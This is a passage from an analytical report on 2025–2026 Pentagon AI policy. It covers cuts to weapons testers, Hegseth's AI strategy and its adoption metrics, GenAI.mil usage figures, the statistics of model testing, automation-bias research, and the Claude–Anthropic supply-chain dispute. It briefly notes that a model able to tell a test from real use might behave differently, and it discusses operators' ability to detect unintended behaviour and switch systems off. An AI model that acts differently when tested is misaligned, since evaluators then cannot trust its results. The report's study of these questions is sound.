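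GAO found that the deputies' former executive rank had put the office "on more equal standing" with the leaders of weapons programs and helped persuade the services that its views mattered. The deputies had also kept the office running through changes of administration and director. The current director told GAO he was working to turn the deputy jobs into senior supervisory posts, though still below executive rank. The deputies' loss of rank is the best-documented change in incentives from the episode, because establishing it doesn't require guessing anyone's motives.

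Testers who watched their colleagues leave at short notice may hesitate to criticize a favored program, but this is an inference and not something GAO found.

### The November 2025 overhaul

In November 2025 Hegseth announced a wider reform of how the Pentagon buys weapons. The reform replaced program executive officers, who each supervised a group of programs, with "portfolio acquisition executives" and renamed the arrangement the Warfighting Acquisition System. "Speed to delivery is now our organizing principle," he said at the National War College, according to Military Times. He also said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

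Acquisition risk is the chance that a purchase wastes money, runs late or disappoints. Operational risk is the chance that troops fail or die in the field, including for lack of equipment. Hegseth argues that a cautious buying system passes danger to soldiers, who have to fight without the new weapon, rather than removing it. This is often true of cheap drones. If one model in five turns out to be useless, the Pentagon loses some money, but units still have the other four.

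The argument that accepting more acquisition risk lowers the danger to troops fails when a fault stays hidden until combat, because soldiers then bear the risk. For example, testers had seen the Patriot misidentify aircraft as missiles, but nobody corrected the fault, and two British airmen died. The argument therefore depends on finding faults early and cheaply, which is the work of the people the Pentagon had just laid off.

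Hegseth ordered the testers cut and said in his speech that he accepted more risk in buying weapons. The Pentagon's reduced testing under him can therefore be explained without the bureaucratic self-interest that critics ascribe to officials. The law still requires operational tests before full-rate production of a major weapon, but it does not require the test office to oversee middle-tier programs, and the responsible-AI tenets are not binding. Since January 2026, a new board has been able to waive testing rules that are not set by statute.

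GAO reported that action officers worry the services could choose the faster middle tier to escape operational and live-fire tests. That is a concern about what might happen, and claims about motive need more evidence. A service may choose the middle tier because it wants the equipment sooner, and the paperwork would be the same either way. Programs that switched to the middle tier after a bad test, or shortly before a required one, would be better evidence of avoidance.

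Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the cuts "reckless and damaging." At the time, members of Congress were also worried about oversight of Golden Dome, the administration's planned missile defense. In their August 2026 letter, lawmakers reasonably asked whether the services or defense companies had a say in which programs the office stopped overseeing, but the question does not establish that they did.

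### The case for the cuts

Supporters of the cuts can argue that the central office duplicates work, since every service has its own testers. Hegseth said he aimed to return the office to the duties set by law. Some of the programs removed from its list had finished testing or no longer existed. The office also used its partial recovery to rebuild in cyber and space, so its leaders seem to have had some freedom to choose which expertise to prioritize.

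GAO itself concluded in December 2025 that the Pentagon's test policies did not consistently follow leading practices, which rely on quick, repeated rounds of testing. The policies for major programs and for the middle tier, which together account for most spending on weapons, largely did not call for involving testers early. A tester who arrives near the end can do little except delay a nearly finished product. Ding described this waterfall problem in the Aegis and Patriot programs, and it gives program managers a legitimate reason to resent testing.

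The argument is even stronger for AI. If the operational test office has no suitable method for testing a model that changes every few months, 126 posts alone would not have enabled it to tell a commander whether to trust one. Delay also has drawbacks. War on the Rocks criticizes the Pentagon's current capacity for evaluation but calls the removal of many earlier barriers to AI "long overdue".

But this case supports reforming the office more than shrinking it. GAO complained that testers came in too late and recommended bringing them in sooner. That takes more of their time, because a tester who follows a drone program from its first design has to stay with it for years instead of attending a trial at the end. According to the lawmakers' letter, by August 2026 the Pentagon and the services had acted on none of the 13 recommendations GAO made in December.

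The speed of the order also counts against the official explanation. The office had seven days to give up its contractors, which left little time to arrange access to its own data, and two months without that access made oversight less efficient. The Pentagon has not published the review that identified the redundant functions or the calculation behind the $300 million. Congress responded in its defense policy act for 2026 by requiring the defense secretary to request enough money for the director to fulfill the office's legal duties.

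The cuts are harder to defend for the responsible-AI team, because the team's job was to speed up adoption. Seven of its ten posts were left empty. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should count as the same thing as AI that works in operations. He also thinks the vacancies will make it harder to teach troops when not to rely on a machine. GAO similarly told the Pentagon that filling the posts would help the chief AI office reach its own goal of accelerating AI.

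## The January 2026 strategy and its adoption measures

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth signed a six-page memorandum titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). In it, he directed the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force, told the chief AI office how to speed up adoption, and called military AI a race in which "speed wins". Three days later, he presented the strategy in a speech at SpaceX's headquarters in Texas.

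### Seven projects

Most of the strategy rests on seven "pace-setting projects". Several involve AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

- Swarm Forge brings elite units and technology companies together to find and test new ways of fighting with AI and against it.
- Agent Network develops agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.
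- Ender's Foundry speeds up AI-based combat simulation.
- Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".
- Project Grant aims to deter enemies through "dynamic pressure" instead of fixed military postures.
- GenAI.mil gives about three million staff access to commercial AI models.
- Enterprise Agents develops a standard way to build and deploy agents for office work.

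Hegseth set the same pace for GenAI.mil, where an error might spoil a memo, and for AI agents used in strikes, where an error could kill the wrong people. Each project had six months to show a first result with real users. Each has one leader, who reports progress every month to the deputy secretary and to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Every service, combatant command and defense agency also had 30 days to name at least three projects of its own, which the chief AI office would rank by speed and impact.

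Hegseth wanted the department to treat cycle time and adoption rates as "decisive variables". He told the chief AI office to measure how quickly each project deployed its systems, how much people used them and how they affected missions. Future funding would depend mainly on the usage and mission figures. Exercises that made no meaningful use of AI would face a budget review. An office that refused the chief AI office's request for data would have to justify the refusal within seven days.

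### The Barrier Removal Board

Hegseth also wrote that the department must eliminate "blockers" in areas including security authorizations, testing, certification and contracting. He told Michael to set up a Barrier Removal Board that would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute and escalate other obstacles for an immediate decision.

The board therefore can't cancel the operational tests that the law requires before full-rate production of a major weapon, or waive the AI provisions in the defense policy act for 2026. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) lists these provisions, which include a cybersecurity policy for AI and a team to set standards for testing models. But that team's framework is not due until June 2027, too late for the first round of pace-setting projects.

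The department itself wrote many of the rules on testing AI. The operational test office's 2024 manual on AI, for example, requires the government to test a contractor's model on data that the contractor did not use to train it, and requires program managers to track a model's performance after deployment. Read literally, the memorandum allows the board to waive both requirements, along with the responsible-AI tenets. It might also allow the board to waive the senior reviews under Directive 3000.09, because the directive is policy, not law. But Hegseth did not mention the directive, and it gives the deputy secretary the power to waive those reviews.

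The memorandum does not specify who sits on the board, and it does not require the board to consult testers or publish its waivers. Michael runs the board, oversees the chief AI office and receives the monthly progress reports, so the official responsible for speed also decides which safeguards are causing delays. The advantage is that one official can quickly settle questions that several offices might argue over for months.

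Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, makes a different criticism of the board, that it deals with obstacles one at a time after they appear and creates no permanent process for approval. If Air Force testers approve a model for monitoring aircraft engines, the Navy does not have to accept or even read their evidence when it considers the same model for ship turbines. A permanent agreement on such cases would save more time than a monthly meeting and reduce the number of programs that need waivers.

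The memorandum describes blockers mostly as policies and procedures, but Hegseth went further in his speech at SpaceX, saying, "We will take a wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress." Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, the department's own account, reports that Hegseth named test and evaluation among the barriers. It summarizes this part of the speech as being about eliminating "naysayers".

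Hegseth may have meant officials who hoard data or leave paperwork unsigned, but he did not explain how to tell them from testers with sound objections. Less than eight months earlier, he had cut the operational test office's civilian posts by three quarters. A tester deciding whether to delay a pace-setting project would have reason to consider both the speech and the cuts. The speech is evidence that testers faced pressure, but not that any of them gave in to it.

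### What "imperfect alignment" means

One sentence in the memorandum may bear directly on loss of control. Hegseth told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks ...", but he did not define alignment. The sentence comes directly between his instruction to measure adoption rates and his order to measure the speed of deployment.

If he used the word as AI researchers do, he was accepting that some of the department's AI would not reliably do what its users wanted. But people in large organizations also say they "align" when they agree on a plan. If he meant that, he was telling officials not to wait until every office agreed.

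The memorandum's wording favors the everyday meaning of "alignment." Hegseth used forms of the word twice more, once for consistency with the president's AI plan and once for consistency between older guidance and his new orders. The passage is about delay, and waiting for offices to agree is a common cause of it. On the other hand, the memorandum is a strategy for AI, and a researcher might use "the risks of imperfect alignment" to describe a model that misbehaves. The text is ambiguous, so anyone who quotes the line as an admission that the Pentagon will field misaligned AI is claiming more than the text supports.

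The strategy increases the danger whichever sense of "alignment" Hegseth meant. If he meant the technical sense, he set no limit on how imperfect a system could be and made no exception for weapons. If he meant agreement among offices, he still listed testing among the areas where blockers must be removed, and testing is how people find out that a model is misaligned.

Hegseth also redefined responsible AI in the speech as "objectively truthful" AI that staff use securely and lawfully. This definition omits the 2020 principle that people should be able to detect unintended behavior and switch a system off. Hegseth did not repeal that principle, but he told the chief AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum. The memorandum also requires contracts to allow "any lawful use" of a model.

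### How GenAI.mil reached 1.5 million users

The department has promoted GenAI.mil to its own staff more heavily than any other project. The website lets them use commercial AI models, at first only a version of Google's Gemini. Joshua Marcuse, who worked on it and directs defense strategy at Google's public-sector business, reports in CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026) that the site opened 54 days after the order to launch it.

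GenAI.mil appeared on desktops in December 2025. Some employees wondered at first whether it was genuine, but posters around the Pentagon and an email from Hegseth reassured them, according to Joint Base San Antonio. Hegseth called the launch "a giant step toward mass AI adoption". The site offered Gemini, which was cleared for sensitive but unclassified information, so staff could use it for much of their ordinary work. By February all but one of the services had made the site their preferred AI platform, DefenseScoop reported.

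Michael gave the best-known figures in a June 12 talk, transcribed in Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026). He said that only 80,000 of the department's 3.5 million people were AI users in December 2025, and that 1.5 million were now "using AI every day". He said staff had not known where to find the tools or what the rules were, "so we just blew through that". He had given the same two totals in May, but Smith (2026), in *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*, dated the lower one to a year earlier. Fortune (2026) described the 80,000 as users of commercial AI tools, so the figure may leave out people who used software the services built themselves.

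Early growth was fast. A month after the launch, an official said the site had logged more than 800,000 unique users, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. By early February there were 1.1 million. The technology had not changed much in that month, so the jump is good evidence that the department had been holding back people who wanted these tools. Hegseth's campaign must also account for some of the growth, but the totals don't show how much, because access, demand and pressure from the top all arrived in the same week.

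Michael's claim of 1.5 million daily users is doubtful. About two weeks after his talk, the Department of War (2026) reported that just over 1.6 million people "have used" GenAI.mil. If 1.5 million of them used it every day, almost everyone who had ever tried it had become a daily user. The department also reported "tens of millions" of prompts in six months. Even 99 million prompts would average about 62 per person, or two or three a week. Some people joined late and some used other AI tools, but these numbers look much more like occasional use.

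The most recent figure is more than two million users in a single week, which Graham (2026) reported on September 24 in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. That is more people than the site had attracted in its first six months. The department had recently extended access to ChatGPT and Grok, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported at the start of September in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*.

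### What a user count misses

A count of users measures reach. The chief AI office can use it to check that the site works and that people can find it, and to spot bases with very few users, which may have a network problem or a commander who has banned the tool. A cumulative count is less useful because it can never fall, even if half the people counted tried the tool once and gave up.

Neither kind of count shows how people use the answers. Michael said that staff use the site to write job descriptions and draft reports to Congress, and that a report that used to take 200 hours of staff time could take five. He did not say how many of the five hours were spent checking. If the model invents a figure and nobody notices, the count and the hours saved stay the same. Fortune noted that the quality of the work was still unproven.

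Training has not kept up with access. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) reported that 50,000 people had signed up for a one-hour training course, with more on a waiting list. That is about 3 percent of the users Michael claimed. He compared the risks to those of a web browser, which staff can also misuse. The comparison fits people who look up forbidden things, but it doesn't cover automation bias, because staff don't use browsers to generate reports that they then sign.

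The number of users is also a poor measure of loss-of-control exposure. A dozen officers who let an agent assign reconnaissance flights have given it far more authority than a million people who draft emails with a chatbot. The number of agents would be a little more informative, but estimates vary widely. Marcuse counted 100,000 that staff had built on GenAI.mil, while the department reported hundreds of thousands in its notice, and neither specified what the agents were allowed to do.

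Managers who know that a number affects their budgets have a reason to raise it in the easiest way, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. Suppose two offices each have 500 people. The manager of the first asks everyone to log in on Monday and have the chatbot tidy up an email, and 480 people do. In the second, 50 maintenance planners search old repair records with the chatbot, check every answer against the original record, and find a part that keeps failing. If funding follows usage, the first office gets more money.

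This pressure could also discourage honesty. An office's score will fall if a supervisor tells staff to stop using the tool for a task it does badly, or if an employee reports an error that leads others to stop. This is a prediction from the incentives, and nobody has yet shown that Pentagon staff behave this way on GenAI.mil. The services' earlier conduct makes it plausible, though, since the Air Force concentrated on demonstrations when money depended on showing progress toward a joint network.

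Hegseth paired usage with mission impact, and a good measure of impact would favor the maintenance planners. But a computer can count logins, while someone has to investigate whether a tool improved a mission. The department's leaders have mostly quoted the user count in public. Michael also mentioned case studies of what people use the site for, which would be much better evidence of whether it helps.

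### The 30-day rule and 3,000 trials

Hegseth objected to the department using models that were "months or years old". He ordered the chief AI office to get the latest models to users within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. His reasoning has some merit, since older models are often less capable and attackers know their weaknesses better.

Courtney found that the services' security authorizations routinely take three to six months, so the normal route can't meet the deadline. He suggests that GenAI.mil could help if security officials approved the platform once and then added new models to it. The department has beaten the deadline at least once. According to Marcuse, Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash to the Pentagon and the public on the same day, May 19, 2026. Approving a platform protects the network but doesn't establish whether a new model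 gives correct answers.

A simple calculation shows how much testing fits into 30 days. Suppose a model labels vehicles in drone images, and commanders want to know that it makes a serious mistake less than once in 1,000 images. Testers show it *n* images and it makes no mistakes. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To be 95 percent confident, the testers find the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

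(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

By the statisticians' rule of three, testers who see no failures in 300 trials can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. To show that it is below about 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Days at 100 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 |
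| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300 |

At 100 trials a day, the testers would finish on the last day the rule allows, with no time left for security checks or installation. One mistake would raise the requirement to about 4,700 trials. If the supplier then released a new model, the testers would have to start again, because the 3,000 results would apply only to the old one. A rate of 1 in 1,000 is also not especially strict, since a headquarters that used the model 1,000 times a day would see about one serious mistake a day.

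The calculation depends on several assumptions, most of which are likely to make the result look better than it should in military use. The trials have to be independent. If 3,000 images come from 100 drone flights, with 30 nearly identical pictures from each, the testers may have little more than 100 independent trials and could rule out only failure rates above about 3 percent. The trials must also represent real use, and Maven's archived video did not. An enemy makes this worse by looking for conditions in which a model fails, and a model that could distinguish a test from real use might behave differently in each.

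The testers must also be able to recognize failures, and the model, its instructions and its settings must stay the same throughout. A tester can judge a vehicle label in seconds but might need 15 minutes to judge a battle plan. At that rate, 100 trials a day would take 25 hours of expert time, or about three people working full days.

Testers don't have to start over as completely as the arithmetic implies. If a new version differs only slightly from the old one, earlier results are still some evidence about it. Testers can also reuse their 3,000 cases, and a computer can run all the ones with known answers in an afternoon. But a small change to a model can cause failures in cases it used to handle, and a supplier that has seen the test cases may train its next model on them. The operational test manual's rule about independent data guards against such training unless the board waives it.

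The 30-day rule is therefore easy to defend for a chatbot whose drafts people read and correct, but much harder for a targeting tool, where each trial may need a flight or an exercise. Courtney proposes sorting AI into three levels. Chatbots and other office tools would get automated checks within 72 hours. Aids for intelligence analysis or logistics would get a 15-day review, which at 100 trials a day would be enough to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 500. AI for weapons and targeting would go through the full testing process, with no fixed time limit. Hegseth's memorandum makes no such distinction.

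### Is delay the larger risk?

Hegseth justifies speed by arguing that other countries won't wait. In his speech he contrasted the Pentagon's "peacetime science fair" with its rivals' "wartime arms race", according to The Daily Signal. Michael argued at the Hudson Institute that China takes greater risks with AI, and suggested that its leaders might use it to replace officers they don't trust. When industry leaders called in September for a slowdown in AI development, the Pentagon's top AI officer said "unilateral disarmament" was the wrong approach.

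The department's experience with GenAI.mil supports part of this argument. Nearly three quarters of a million additional people adopted the tool within about a month of getting access, which suggests that the old rules had kept many people from a tool they would have used. People also learn a chatbot's faults by using it, and they can start with tasks where mistakes do little harm. Outside experts saw merit in the wider reforms too. Mike Brown, who used to run the Defense Innovation Unit, told Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms* that he was "very enthused" by the combination of the November 2025 changes to defense purchasing and Hegseth's reorganization of the Pentagon's innovation offices, ordered in a separate January memorandum.

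Michael's point about China is weaker than it looks. If Chinese commanders really do hand decisions to unchecked systems, some of those systems will fail, and copying their speed would lead to the same failures. What matters is how soon each side has AI that works in combat. An army that fields a tool, loses confidence in it and withdraws it may end up behind one that spent an extra month on testing.

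Testing also doesn't have to cause much delay. As an invented example, suppose the old model makes 5 serious mistakes in every 1,000 images. The new one probably makes 2, but there is a 10 percent chance that something went wrong in training and it makes 50. If the department switches without testing, it should expect an average of 6.8 mistakes per 1,000 images (90 percent of 2 plus 10 percent of 50), which is worse than keeping the old model. A single day of 100 trials would usually reveal which model it had, because the faulty one would make about five mistakes and the good one usually none. In general, quick tests catch large failures, and only rare failures take months to rule out. Most of the delay Courtney describes comes from paperwork and repeated reviews, which the department could cut without reducing testing.

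The deadlines fit bureaucratic pressure better than military need. The 30-day deadline runs from a company's release date, and the projects' six-month deadline ran from the date of the memorandum. Neither depends on when American forces expect to fight. The war with Iran gave commanders a reason to hurry, but it began after Hegseth had set the timetable.

Hegseth claimed to weigh two risks but arranged to measure only one. The department tracks how fast systems arrive and how many people use them, and its leaders receive monthly reports. None of the memorandum's measures counts errors, accidents or systems that units had to withdraw. Courtney notes that the monthly reports focus on new systems and overlook older ones whose performance is slipping. Hegseth wrote that failure "accelerates learning", but that requires someone to record the failures. Without those records, nobody can tell whether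 he was right about which risk is larger.

Bryan Clark, a defense analyst at the Hudson Institute who approves of treating AI as a basic technology like electricity, pointed out that the strategy does not discuss whether operators can trust the AI's results, or whether someone has to test them separately before commanders rely on them. When the Hudson Institute's interviewer asked Michael about the risks of AI, he said he was talking about the average employee and not about "the warfighters". His reassurance therefore covers only GenAI.mil, but Hegseth ordered rapid model updates "across all echelons".

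## The Iran war, the dispute with Anthropic and the June 2026 memorandum

Michael's reassurance about the average employee did not apply to Central Command, where staff were using Claude, a commercial language model made by the American company Anthropic, to help choose targets. When the United States went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic were in a dispute over what the military could do with Claude. Within days the department ordered the model off its networks, but kept using it in the war.

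### A thousand targets in a day

Central Command used Claude through the Maven Smart System, Palantir's digital map for finding and assigning targets. War on the Rocks reports that the combination generated and ranked roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than double the pace of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American forces carried out 13,000 strikes over 38 days, or about 340 a day. The Maven program claims to have since reached 5,000 targets in a single day.

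These totals can't show how often officers accepted the software's suggestions, because commanders may strike a listed target several times or not at all. The first day's list may also include sites that planners had studied for years, in which case Claude would mostly have sorted targets that people had already examined. War on the Rocks does not separate Claude's work from that of Maven's older image-recognition algorithms.

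Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said during the war that people would always make the final decision about what to shoot. Public accounts do not give the number of people who reviewed the targets or the time they spent on each. A rough calculation shows how much those details matter. Suppose one person checks each target, without breaks, during an eight-hour shift:

| Time spent on each target | Reviewers needed for 1,000 targets a day | Reviewers needed for 5,000 targets a day |
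|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3 | 11 |
| 10 minutes | 21 | 105 |
| 1 hour | 125 | 625 |

A 20-person cell like the one Probasco studied could give each of 1,000 targets almost ten minutes if its members did nothing else. At 5,000 targets a day, they would have less than two minutes for each. Real reviews usually involve an analyst, a lawyer and a commander, which would leave each reviewer even less time per target. Central Command may well have had enough staff, since it is a large headquarters with help from elsewhere. But a rule that a person must approve each strike does not show that the person had time to find a mistake.

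The error that drew the most attention was a strike on a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the war. The New York Times reported in March 2026 that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible and traced the mistake to outdated targeting data. That finding does not establish that Claude or Maven played any part. An old record that labels a building as military could mislead an officer working by hand as easily as it could mislead a model. AI may still have contributed indirectly, because a faster process leaves people less time to notice that a record is old. To settle the question, investigators would need to know what the software displayed about the site, which sources it used, and how reviewers acted on that information.

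The available measurements of the software's accuracy don't provide an error rate for the targets in Iran. The corps evaluation that put Maven well behind human analysts dates from 2024 and concerned image recognition. War on the Rocks also cites HalluLens, a test of how often language models invent facts, in which leading models gave false answers to 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. Those models answered from memory, while a model in a targeting system can consult intelligence reports, and newer models may do better. The figures are still a good reason to test Claude on military tasks.

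### Why operators trust too much or too little

Psychologists have studied automation bias since the 1990s, mostly with students and members of the public. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students watch gauges and respond to events in a simulated flying task. Some students had a very reliable but imperfect computer that alerted them to events and recommended actions. When the computer missed an event, these students responded correctly only 59 percent of the time, while students without it caught 97 percent of the same events. When the computer recommended something wrong, its users followed the advice about 65 percent of the time, although accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it.

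People who miss an event have usually stopped looking because they expect an alert, while people who follow bad advice do so despite having a reason to doubt it. In targeting, the first error could mean overlooking a threat that Maven did not mark, and the second could mean approving a building as a target when an analyst's own photographs show that it is a clinic.

A more recent experiment was closer to a decision to kill. Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw a quick series of aerial images marked as enemies or allies, then had to classify one of the images from memory and decide whether to fire on it. A robot gave its own opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, participants usually changed their answers, and their accuracy fell from about 70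 percent to about 50 percent, the level expected by chance.

The experiment measures how readily people defer to random advice from a machine, so it can't show whether they would do better or worse with a tool that is usually right. The participants also saw each image only briefly, so they remembered it poorly and had good reason to want help. An analyst with a long video and a second source might resist bad advice more often.

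Trust in AI also varies with knowledge of it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance leveled off among the most knowledgeable. If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course could make some of them more likely to trust a tool too much. However, the study covered ordinary adults, and a course that focused on a tool's failures might have the opposite effect.

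People also abandon useful tools. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had watched a forecasting program make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform a human. This may help explain why special operators in Somalia disconnected Maven's first algorithms. They saw the software draw boxes around the wrong things, and the errors kept interrupting their work.

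The most important difference between the two cases may be whether users can see the errors. A wrong box on a video is obvious at once, but an officer who approves a wrong target from a ranked list may never find out, because the building is destroyed whether or not the target was correct, and analysts may not return to it for weeks. In a fast campaign, operators could therefore grow more confident in a tool without learning anything about its accuracy. None of these experiments tested that directly.

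Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, writes that some operators accept AI recommendations to save time, while others insist on verification even when the system reports high confidence. Two allied teams with the same information could therefore fire at different moments, wasting aircraft time or missing the target. She proposes common rules under which high-confidence identifications could permit immediate action, medium ones would need human review, and low ones would need more intelligence.

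Kreps's proposal would make units more consistent, but it would be safe only if the confidence scores were accurate. About nine in ten identifications reported at 90 percent confidence should be correct, including on unfamiliar ground and against an enemy using decoys. Otherwise the rule would excuse people from checking the errors that the system reports with the highest confidence. Kreps also wants every recommendation to carry a record of its time, model version and supporting evidence. These records would let investigators reconstruct AI's part in an error such as the one at Minab and help testers check whether the scores were accurate.

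War on the Rocks argues that hurried testing leads to both overtrust and disuse. Operators defer to fluent answers with precise coordinates, but they stop using a tool when it fails them and nobody has identified its weaknesses. The argument is plausible and consistent with the experiments, but the article offers no evidence that either problem occurred in Iran.

### "Any lawful use"

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers, according to an Anthropic court petition summarized in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. In July the company signed a $200 million contract. It was the first developer to put a frontier model on the government's classified networks, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* notes, so for a time the department depended on it for classified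 work.

In September 2025, while negotiating with Anthropic over whether to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic writes that it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It did not object to AI in targeting as such. Its limits, as the company described them, allowed Claude to rank targets for officers to approve, which is how Central Command says it works.

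Hegseth then extended the demand to the whole department through the "any lawful use" clause in his January 2026 strategy. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes these dates from the appeals court's opinion, Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on February 24 and gave him until February 27 to accept. Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain.

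On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk". On March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems as soon as practical and within 180 days, by September 2. Contractors could no longer use them on Pentagon work. The label had usually applied to companies tied to foreign adversaries.

Amodei refused, arguing that today's frontier models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that the company could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon unrestricted access. He accepted that the military, not private firms, must make operational decisions. He said his two exceptions concerned broad areas of use and would not involve Anthropic in particular missions, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

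Pentagon officials saw a supplier trying to keep control over a tool that troops depend on. Anthropic trains some of its restrictions into Claude, so the model may decline a task even if the contract allows it. The department feared that the company could change Claude in ways that stopped it from doing work the government considered authorized and necessary. A commander who discovered such a limit during an operation would have no time to negotiate. The Pentagon's defenders can add that elected officials and the law, rather than companies, should decide how the country fights.

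Michael told CNBC on November 20 that Anthropic's terms barred Claude from "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits Anthropic describes, and his account conflicts with the court's summary of the dispute. He may have been describing earlier terms, since the court found that Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers.

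The Pentagon's conduct during the war weakens part of its case. Hegseth had determined that an urgent national security interest required immediate action, yet the military used Claude in the Iran campaign after the talks collapsed. A gradual withdrawal makes sense if sudden removal would endanger troops, and the order allowed for one. But continuing to use Claude also suggests that commanders found it useful and did not expect it to fail them within the next few weeks.

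### From one vendor to eight

On May 1 the department raised the number of frontier-model suppliers authorized for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. The change gave the Pentagon alternatives to Anthropic and more bargaining power over terms, and it reduced the harm any one company could do by withdrawing. The department, which took over a year to approve a single piece of software, moved quickly when a senior leader wanted a replacement.

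Each additional supplier also adds to the testers' work. If eight companies each released a new model every three months, the department would receive 32 a year, or one every 11 days. Under the January rule that models must reach users within 30 days, it would have to evaluate two or three at once. War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon did not expand its testing staff, facilities or legal capacity to match.

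Replacing Claude inside a targeting system would mean that officers had to relearn when to doubt the tool, and the instructions that developers had written for Claude might work less well with a new model. The Pentagon accepted these drawbacks to remove a supplier's restrictions. This fits the theory that officials fight hardest over authority, even when doing so takes a working tool away from troops.

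### Two laws and two rulings

The government relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The district court in San Francisco and the appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, reached opposite results because the laws define a supply chain risk differently:

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create the risk | An adversary | Any person |
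| Broadest conduct covered | Otherwise subverting a system | Otherwise manipulating a system |
| Court and date | San Francisco, August 27, 2026 | D.C. Circuit, September 25, 2026 |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while the Washington case was pending. Thubron reports in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that the judges described Anthropic's likely harm as mostly financial and the Pentagon's concern as wartime procurement. They agreed to hear the case quickly.

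In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the law was about hostile sabotage and did not cover a company that openly enforced its contract terms. She also found that officials had violated the First Amendment by trying to make a "public example" of Anthropic for criticizing them.

ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority in Washington, and Judge Neomi Rao had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions. They held that using training to build restrictions into Claude counts as manipulating its design and operation, whatever the motive. They also accepted that Hegseth could make a clean break instead of reviewing each use of Claude separately, which would have been slow and uncertain.

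The majority rejected the claim of retaliation because the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic throughout its years of public advocacy on AI safety and acted only when the company refused the contract term. That reasoning is reasonable, but the social media announcements and Lin's findings suggest retaliation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that the law covers only subversive or deceptive conduct. She warned that the government could now blacklist any contractor that honestly enforces a term officials dislike.

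The ruling is broad enough to matter for AI safety generally. Developers train nearly every commercial model to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading, the department could treat almost any of them as a supply chain risk. National Law Review extends the point to ordinary features such as software updates. Companies that want Pentagon business now have a strong reason to remove restrictions before anyone complains. The ruling still allows them to make a model more accurate or easier to supervise, and the Pentagon has no evident reason to object.

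On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. On November 18, the government urged the full court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The request still appeared to be pending in early December. Anthropic can work with other federal agencies in the meantime.

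The judges ruled on the statutes, the contract dispute and the company's constitutional rights. They did not decide whether Claude is reliable enough for an autonomous weapon. That was the technical question behind Amodei's refusal, and it remains one for testers.

### The June memorandum

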